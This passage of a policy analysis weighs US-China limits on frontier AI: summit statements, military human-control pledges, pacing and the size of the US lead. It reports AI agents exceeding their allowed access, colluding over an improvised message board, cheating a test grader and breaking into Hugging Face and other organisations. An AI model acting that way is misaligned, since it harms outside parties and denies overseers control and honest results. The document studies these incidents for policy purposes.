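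Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Guo suggested that talks were delayed because Beijing could see an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to. Bessent, who was leading the AI talks with China, was part of that fight and had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for being slow to restrict chip exports.

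### Shenzhen: "joint guardrails"

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. They were attending the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies (APEC). The US had tightened its chip controls three days earlier.

China published its account the same day. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI, and should ensure that it "always remains under human control". NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that, according to the Chinese readout, both sides also pledged greater cooperation on AI and promised an action plan for the overall relationship. The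 White House had not released a readout by 20 November, so the American account comes from public remarks by Trump and Bessent.

Trump's remarks that week are hard to reconcile. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that he told the APEC leaders the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good". He added that it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. But Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate AI regulations for safety and would work on them together.

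On 20 November, back in Washington, Trump went further, telling reporters that super intelligence might be "too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the US radio network NPR.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because at APEC Trump was objecting to "globalist" rules, by which he seems to mean rules from international bodies with authority over American companies. An arrangement between two presidents would not give such bodies that authority, and Kratsios had drawn the same distinction in September. But Trump departed from his own position on the morning of the Washington talks, when he wanted to leave AI as it was and wrote that "Our guardrail is the DOJ" (Department of Justice).

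It isn't clear why Trump moved. NPR notes that he was under pressure over a growing number of US technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. He may also have wanted something to show for the trip, which had produced few concrete results.

Nobody has said what the guardrails would limit. Trump's term could cover a ban on some use of AI, a common safety test or a general promise of good behaviour. He gave no date for negotiating them and didn't say how either country would apply them. He was also describing a future step, so at most he and Xi have agreed to set guardrails later. The closest thing in the Chinese account of the meeting is the call for coordination on safety. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams on both sides should now put the presidents' understandings into practice. Officials can't do that for guardrails until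 they are told what the presidents' understanding is.

### Humans in military decisions

Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen in an interview with the business channel CNBC on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him putting it in three ways:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
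- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These would be very different commitments. Some warships carry guns that can track and fire at an incoming missile without a person approving the shot. A rule covering any military decision would forbid that, while a rule covering only the launch of major operations would allow it, along with most other military uses of AI. The narrowest version would require little change, since neither government is known to want software to start a war. The word "involved" is also as vague as "human control" was in the sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi agreed to in Lima in 2024.

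Read most broadly, this understanding would go well beyond the Lima sentence, but it is less formal. Both governments included the Lima sentence in their readouts, whereas VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. The Chinese account includes only Xi's general call for human control. He had said almost the same thing at the White House in September, so his words in Shenzhen do not confirm a new military commitment.

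They are compatible with an agreement, though, and there is some reason to believe Bessent. Before the trip he had said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", so the subject was probably on the agenda. Inventing an agreement would also have been risky, because Beijing could have denied it the next day. Most likely, the presidents agreed on the principle in conversation and nobody settled the wording.

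Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding. In the same interview, he argued that American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. These positions are compatible as long as the understanding requires only what both militaries already do. They would be harder to reconcile if one side came to think that removing people from a decision would help it win.

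Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council described that temptation to VOA, saying that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Unless someone defines in advance which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. Liao also said there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without them, officials would struggle to choose between Bessent's three versions.

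*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

### Pacing and the Miami meeting

None of these outcomes sets a speed, a cap or a safety condition for training the next model. Trump rejected slowing down in September, and his November remarks on guardrails did not reverse that. Published accounts of the meetings don't record Xi asking for a slowdown either. He spoke of safety risks and human control, but a government could address both while building models as fast as it can.

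The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected comes closest to a foundation for pacing, because making larger training runs conditional on safety would require tests that both countries trust. Neither government has confirmed that an exchange has begun.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit on 14–15 December, at Trump's golf club in Miami. Besides AI, they have urgent trade business there, because they have yet to finalise tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and their truce runs out on 10 January. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides may prefer to start with something that shows results.

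No AI agenda for the G20 summit in Miami is public. A text on guardrails would probably have to come from the presidents' own meeting, because the United States, the host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump may also find it harder to keep any promises he makes, because his party lost both chambers of Congress in the November midterms. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, told CNA that he expects relations with China to become more confrontational once the new Congress convenes in January.

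## What would the United States gain or lose by limiting frontier AI?

Limits on frontier AI would give American companies time to fix the security and control failures that their own systems exposed in 2026. They would also shrink the US lead over China somewhat, unless China accepted limits too. Trump and his officials have mostly argued for keeping the lead. The strongest evidence for slowing down is that American laboratories' AI agents broke into outside computer systems several times in 2026.

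### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents an extremely difficult hacking test. Each agent had to break into software and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution.

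Agents stuck on the unsolved tasks rarely gave up. One left a request for help in a shared software store, and others replied, which turned the store into a message board. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that started the board passed its work to a successor with more computing power, and the successor assigned jobs to the rest. The agents also found a way onto the internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

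Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the attack. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack itself (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic grader worked, rather than to steal answers. Most agents could already produce the right answer by cheating, so the break-in could not have raised their scores, but they wrongly inferred that the grader would check how they had got the answer.

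Some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment but took part in the attack anyway. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because the attack looked unauthorised, then resumed when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to join. On 19 July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and the company finally discovered the intrusion through a security alert that day.

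The investigation was limited because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The researchers took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she personally saw the attack as a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI also called it a "warning shot".

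The attack does not by itself show that development should slow, because better containment might have been enough to prevent it. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it puts on its public products. When it later ran the test with its usual ChatGPT setup, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Monitoring the company already used elsewhere would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

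But OpenAI had not used the tools it had. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI then tightened its controls, but in September another internal model got around them. The second failure is better evidence for slowing down than the first, because by then OpenAI knew what to look for.

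### Other break-ins and the pauses that followed

Other developers had similar trouble. The list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* includes these cases:

- Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations.
- Meta said in August that its Muse model had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a security test gave it internet access.
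- Google said in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, by guessing passwords in one case and finding login details in a public repository in the other two. It disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal asked.

These break-ins mostly happened in security tests, where developers ask a model to hack something, so they are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. METR's wider count is more relevant. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped a test or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

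Foreign governments may already be among the victims. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* says OpenAI's models also got into systems controlled by the Australian and Canadian governments, but the evidence on Canada is weaker than that suggests. Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI, found attempts on a Canadian government website that resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but it would not confidently attribute them to the company. Washington can apologise to Ottawa for an accident like this, but it would find it much harder to convince Beijing that a similar intrusion was an accident. Any limit that made such accidents rarer would therefore also lower the risk of a crisis with China.

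In response to the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which was still on hold in late August. The company said its response came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". In September, after the second failure, it again delayed training its most powerful models and halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

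Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for a failure. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from his essay that gives two main reasons. Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy the model, and better alignment, meaning a closer match between what the model does and what people intend. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

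Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on its successors, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The wait is a small version of the "speed limit" on self-improvement that Amodei wants in law. In each of these cases, the company chose its own standard and will itself judge whether it has met it.

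### What a Chinese commitment would be worth

A company or country that slows down alone risks losing its lead, because leads are short. Amodei says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a modest delay can change which of them leads. He says US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay equals about an eighth of a 12-month lead and almost a quarter of a 6-month one.

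In September he argued for a much longer slowdown, to allow an extra year or two of safety work. He estimates that this would use up the entire American lead if Chinese developers kept going at full speed. His plan therefore depends on persuading China to slow down too, through safety talks, or forcing it to, through export controls, and he proposes both.

If both countries slowed by the same amount, the United States would gain time for safety work without losing its position relative to China. New medicines and other benefits would still arrive later, and companies would earn less in the meantime. But the fear of being overtaken would no longer be a reason to refuse an agreement.

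A Chinese commitment would also cover risks that American limits cannot. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to match the July agents soon. If a Chinese company published such a model, anybody could run it without monitoring, and American industry would face attacks from it however cautious it was. The July agents attacked because of a badly designed test, but a criminal group could deliberately direct similar agents to attack.

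Some precautions would help the United States even if China promised nothing. Anthropic is using part of its delay to protect its model weights, because anyone who stole them could immediately erase its lead. Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation. Keeping a model in the laboratory longer makes it harder to copy this way, so an American delay might also slow some Chinese developers a little.

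### The argument for staying ahead

On 26 September, Trump cited the US lead over China in refusing to slow down or share American work. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", he told reporters, according to CBS News.

Whether a joint limit would hurt the leader more than the follower depends on its form. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and both countries agree to stop at a fixed level of capability. The United States would reach that level first, and China would catch up nine months later. If both instead agreed to spend an extra three months testing each new generation of models, the United States would stay at least nine months ahead. Trump's objection is sound against a fixed limit on capability or a slowdown that only the United States adopts, but it is much weaker against an equal slowdown that both countries observe.

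The industry's proposals include both speed limits and ceilings. Anthropic's 14-day wait would limit speed. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which would be a ceiling that changes over time.

Bessent argues, according to AsiaOne, that the US lead is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He presumably reasons that a stronger model can find and repair weaknesses before a weaker one exploits them. Amodei partly agrees, writing that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones.

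But a lead in AI defends only the organisations that can use it, and the US government has sometimes kept the best American models from friendly organisations. In June the Commerce Department blocked all foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the weaknesses (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

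Two weeks after the order, the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department had lifted the restrictions on both models by 30 June, after a review.

Allies lost access to Anthropic's Mythos along with everyone else when the US government banned its use. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, says the government was wrong to withhold the model from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* notes that the ban covered Australia's security agencies. The episode shows that this administration finds it easiest to accept limits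 on who can use a model. The ban cost Anthropic sales but did not require it to build its next model more slowly.

### How long is the American lead?

Trump said the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people say two. He did not say what he was comparing. Measured estimates of the lead are smaller. Tom's Hardware cites a September report in which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, put the gap between leading closed American models and their open-weight competitors at just over four months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, made two earlier estimates. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months. A few months later it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

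| Estimate | Length of lead | What it compares | Share that a six-week delay would use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, September 2026 | 12 to 24 months | Not stated | 6 to 12% |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | US frontier and Chinese models | 12 to 23% |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | 7 months on average | US and Chinese models | About 20% |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Just over 4 months | Closed US and open-weight models | About a third |
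| Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months | All leading models and open-weight models | Almost half |

The open-weight figures measure the gap with China only indirectly. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but China also has closed models, and other countries publish open ones. The figures also leave out unreleased models. OpenAI's July agents ran mainly on a model that the company never intended to release, so the US lead inside the laboratories may be longer than outsiders can measure.

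The average gap across many skills can be larger or smaller than the gap in any one of them. Bessent's argument is about cyberattacks, so it depends on a lead in finding and repairing software weaknesses. A country could be a year ahead in mathematics but only three months ahead in hacking, which would give its defenders only three months to repair weaknesses before its rival caught up.

Distillation makes the number harder to interpret. If a Chinese developer matches an American model's score four months later partly by learning from that model's answers, it might not have reached the score alone. Its progress would slow if the American company released less or blocked copying better. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* offers some evidence of this. People familiar with the Chinese company Z.AI said that safeguards against distillation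 had helped delay its next flagship model, which it had planned for November. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has denied that copying explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

The lead may now be growing. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to anonymous accounts of its internal plans in the same report, but it is looking for computing power in Europe and from Chinese chipmakers. Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind", though Chinese companies have stayed much closer than that in models.

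A month's lead also represents more progress than it used to. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, a six-month lead represents about as much progress as a year's lead did before, and a six-week pause gives up about twice as much progress as it would have then.

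If Trump is right that the lead is at least a year, the United States could slow down for several months without China's help and still be ahead, which weakens his case against braking. If the lead is closer to four months, slowing alone would be dangerous and a Chinese commitment would be worth much more. But cheating would also be more dangerous, since China could pass the United States before anyone noticed, so Washington would have more reason to insist on checking compliance.

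### An accord, investors and voters

The administration's main domestic response was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but companies can ignore it without breaking the law. Amodei welcomed it because it encouraged steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. Trump had ruled out "brakes" three days earlier, but he could sign the accord because it mainly concerns how companies supervise themselves.

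The laboratories have asked for more than that. In June Amodei wanted the government to go beyond Trump's executive order on AI and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November he also wanted the government to block the training or release of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He would let states set stricter rules than Congress in most areas.

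Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that these safety views are often sincere but that commercial motives play a large part. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent enormous sums and face cheaper Chinese models that customers can run themselves. Rules that held back those competitors would protect the American companies' income. OpenAI reportedly supports a bill to restrict China's access to advanced chips. These commercial interests are a good reason to examine each proposal closely. They do not explain why Anthropic would delay its own next model, though a company could hope to gain trust by doing so.

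Anthropic had raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market debut on record, and had good reason to fear disappointing its new shareholders. Yet its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the six-week delay. This suggests that a company can announce a short delay without its share price falling. However, one day's trading cannot show why people bought, and their reaction to a six-week delay is weak evidence of how they would react to a year-long one.

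The evidence on public opinion is thinner. Trahan said exit polls showed AI had mattered in the November midterm elections, but she is leading a push for stricter regulation and has an interest in saying so. KJZZ reports that voters from both parties opposed the unchecked growth of data centres, which communities criticise for their noise and environmental damage. Those voters could slow AI development by refusing permission to build data centres. But their complaints are mostly local and do not show that they want an agreement with China.

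### Why Trump's position moved

Trump's language changed more than his policy did. In mid-September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and on the day he signed the accord he vowed never to "stifle" the technology. By 20 November he had promised joint guardrails with Xi.

Trump may have become more worried about AI. The recent technology outages could have made its dangers feel more immediate, and his remark that AI might be "too super" fits that explanation. But KJZZ does not report that AI caused the outages, and Trump did not connect them to the guardrails.

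His party's defeat in the elections could also have changed his mind, since it came between his two positions. But at the same briefing he urged communities to accept data centres and promised to penalise companies that build them abroad. A president trying to win back voters who are uneasy about AI would probably have softened his stance on data centres first.

Another possibility is that Bessent gained influence. Roytburg reported in September that American officials were already discussing guardrails with China while Trump rejected such guardrails in public. Bessent favours both safety talks and tighter limits on chips, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China and has faced a backlash over the Nvidia scandal. The chip rule came out shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by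 the law firm WilmerHale, quotes the Commerce Department as saying the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Greater influence for Bessent would explain why Trump became tougher on chips and more open to guardrails in the same week. Bessent played down any split and said everyone was following the president's instructions.

Trump may hardly have changed his position. His promise of guardrails did not commit him to any particular limit, and he has not withdrawn his refusal to slow AI development. Bessent's influence probably explains when Trump made the promise, and its lack of detail suggests that Trump has not yet decided what he would give up. If he is mainly worried about attacks on American networks, he should want a specific limit on AI-assisted hacking when he meets Xi in Miami, but another general promise of human control would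 be enough if he mainly wants an announcement.

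## What would China gain or lose by limiting frontier AI?

A joint limit on frontier AI would give China some protection from American models it fears and give its chipmakers time to improve. But if the limit preserved the US lead, China would lose the chance to catch up. So far Beijing has shown most interest in controlling who can obtain the strongest Chinese models and very little in slowing their development.

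### What Beijing wants, and what threatens it

The Chinese government wants AI to raise economic growth, strengthen the armed forces and win influence abroad without weakening the Communist Party's control. In its 2025 "AI+" plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to spread AI through the economy and promised to help developing countries build their own capacity. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing treats development and technological independence as parts of national security. It wants ministries, banks and the military to run AI on their own machines, where no foreign supplier can see the data or cut off the service.

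Frontier models probably threaten Party control less than other AI models do. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks officials are confident they can stop dissidents from using open-weight models to get round state controls, though people often speculate that the models will help dissidents do this. Chinese users must pass several identity checks to reach a large audience online, and developers build some political restrictions into the models. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also require millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

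Cyberattacks worry officials more. Anthropic's Mythos model found old weaknesses in widely used software, and the company restricted access to the model. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's forum on the May summit that Beijing at first suspected hype, or a pretext for denying China access. She says Beijing then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. She thinks this worry gives Beijing a real incentive to agree on practices covering misuse, cyber escalation and crisis communication.

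China might also ask for help with defence. Paul Triolo suggested in the same forum that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of such models. This concession would be hard to win, since the US administration cut off even its closest allies' access to Mythos in June.

A disaster caused by a Chinese model would also likely damage China's reputation, which Webster compares to the recriminations over Covid. He thinks proof that a model had helped create a dangerous pathogen, even in a laboratory, could push leaders towards new controls. But they might still allow open release and instead require developers to remove dangerous material from training data.

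### How seriously officials take the risks

ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* reported that AI safety had risen on Beijing's agenda even before Mythos, but that leaders were still undecided about it. Official guidance has since become more specific. The 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework acknowledged that open-source models could help criminals train malicious ones, but the Carnegie Endowment found the framework's proposed remedy unsatisfying. The third version, published in September 2026, warned for the first time that the most powerful models could get round their safeguards and resist being shut down, according to a Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

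Another official document, a November 2025 white paper on arms control, described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent", according to issue 24 of *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The same issue reports that a senior Chinese legal scholar wanted the central government to have authority to pause the development of systems that pose existential risks. Beijing can already stop a company from releasing a model, in Webster's view, but an explicit power to pause development would be closer to what a pacing agreement needs.

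China's binding AI rules have mostly dealt with matters other than limiting frontier development. Its rules on political censorship of AI services inside the country are unusually well developed. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a rule on AI companions that took effect in July 2026 and tightened protection for children. These rules show that the state can regulate AI companies closely when it wants to, but they provide little evidence of whether it is willing to limit frontier development.

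At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, a day after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Xi Jinping encouraged open source. He also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and closed with an appeal for better measures against loss of control. Some observers took his support for open source as a decision to keep releasing open-weight models whatever the danger, but Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and risk. He cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who cautions that "control" here means more than stopping an AI system from going rogue.

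By then, the commerce ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies over about a month, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Three people familiar with the talks said officials and companies discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. One of them said officials had also considered making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law.

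Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software weaknesses and that Washington might use it against China. This fear does not fully explain the proposed limits. Keeping Chinese models in the country would protect Chinese technology from rivals and deny other attackers a useful tool, but it would not protect a Chinese power grid from an American model. Fear of Mythos can also be a reason to develop AI faster. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, says China needs to develop its own Mythos.

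On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would ban exports of AI systems that are very good at running malicious code, escaping test environments or copying themselves, according to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The core technology of a frontier model, including its weights, would need an export licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

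- Its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on a recognised measure, such as performance or use.

The government took comments until 15 November, and companies have to register relevant exports in the meantime. The commerce ministry says foreigners could still use Chinese AI services through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The draft would therefore limit the release of some models abroad (part of rung 5 on the ladder of possible agreements) but not slow their development in China.

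Safety is also only one purpose of China's export-control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the list has recently served as a source of economic leverage, covering fields China dominates, such as rare-earth processing. The AI additions also protect intellectual property, and some cover translation systems for minority languages, which have little to do with a model escaping human control.

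### Why China would refuse a freeze

China has much less computing power than the United States. Cheung and Wang report that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent as much, which put it two years behind. But the Korea Times' figures imply about 20 per cent, and most measured gaps between the two countries' models are well under two years. The four largest US technology companies also spent far more on AI in 2025, at least $350 billion compared with less than $40 billion by their Chinese counterparts.

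A country that trails in AI gains if the leader slows down. Its chipmakers have longer to improve, and its developers have less ground to make up. It also has less reason to slow down itself, because the leader is likely to run into new dangers first. Several Chinese experts told Webster that they expect American developers to encounter loss of control or other unexpected behaviour first. Chinese officials may believe this would give them time to block a similar model at home.

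A fixed cap on computing power would help China catch up, just as a fixed limit on capability would. OpenAI used about 10^26 FLOP to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Colville, while ChinaTalk cites estimates of roughly 2 × 10^25 for the largest Chinese runs. If both governments banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, American developers would have to stop increasing the size of their runs at once, but Chinese developers could still make theirs five times larger. If the two governments instead let each country double its largest run every year, the American runs would stay five times larger, so Washington would prefer that rule and Beijing would prefer the fixed cap.

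Many people in China read American safety proposals as containment because they often aim to preserve the US lead. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a key part of pacing was keeping the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that Washington would keep tightening export controls however well China behaved.

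China's foreign ministry called the idea of a slowdown "fearmongering", according to Channing Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). The state-run China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". In *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China argues that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem.

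Trump made the opposite accusation, calling efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. The two governments were objecting to different arrangements. A slowdown by American companies alone would help China, while a joint slowdown combined with US chip controls would tend to keep China behind. Both objections would be much weaker if the two sides agreed on a common ceiling and a schedule for easing chip controls, but Washington has not offered either.

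Chinese experts were more open to cooperation than the state media. AI Safety in China collected several of their views around the May summit. These are not government policy, but they influence the debate in Beijing:

- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She preferred "narrow, issue-specific areas where interests overlap and risks are clearly shared".
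- Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted cooperation on cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command. But she warned that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.
- Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wanted the two countries to assess cross-border dangers together, including loss of control over AI agents and misuse by terrorists.
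- The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos as an example of rapidly advancing capabilities. It argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules.

These proposals could produce a serious agreement on incidents, testing and dangerous uses, but none includes a slowdown in China's own AI development. A US negotiator who began with pacing would be starting where even the Chinese experts most open to cooperation have offered the least.

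### Open-weight models and non-state actors

To keep powerful models from non-state actors, as Bessent wants, China would have to limit its open-source policy, which has served it well. The government made open-source code a priority in its 2021 five-year plan, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. ASPI's *China may be closing the AI gates* (2026) says the latest five-year plan explicitly supports spreading Chinese models abroad.

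Open release helps China get round its shortage of computing power, because developers around the world improve its models at their own expense. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to models with public weights. The models are widely used. Every week between February and early July, Chinese models handled more than 30 per cent of the text that US companies processed through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen.

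Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, also expects political benefits. He argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will also accept the technical standards and rules that come with them, a strategy he calls "using technology to carry rules". Keeping the best models closed would weaken this influence. It could also reduce sales in countries that distrust Chinese suppliers. A product director at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) said Americans would not accept its online service unless the company was open.

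But limits on only the strongest models would leave much of this influence in place, and some companies might earn more. Moonshot technicians told a writer for The Strategist that the company's marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models, while its research team preferred open ones. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba has already released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights.

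Several Chinese proposals and company policies would now restrict open release:

| Source of the limit | Models affected | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Bing of Nankai University, proposal in May | Core technology that bears on national security | No open release, or release only within strict limits |
| Two ministries, draft rules in October | Models that meet a size, computing or ranking threshold | Developers would need a licence to export the weights |
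| Moonshot, policy in October | Models that would extend the frontier of cyber capability | The company aims not to publish the weights |
| DeepSeek, policy in December | Models that match the best closed ones in a dangerous field | The company publishes the weights only if it finds a sufficient safety margin |

Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). DeepSeek has a policy that sets conditions for future releases, TechNode reported on 4 December in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The policy has three tiers, according to Inc. Russia. DeepSeek can publish models weaker than the best open ones after ordinary checks. Models in the middle tier need a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee. The strictest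 tier covers models that equal or surpass the leading closed systems in cyberattack, chemical or biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

Moonshot and DeepSeek both judge danger partly by comparison with their competitors, which is a weakness. Suppose a Chinese model reaches Mythos' present hacking ability in a year, when American companies have built something stronger. It would no longer extend the frontier or match the best closed models, so Moonshot's aim and DeepSeek's strictest tier might not cover it, even though it could break into a hospital just as Mythos could today.

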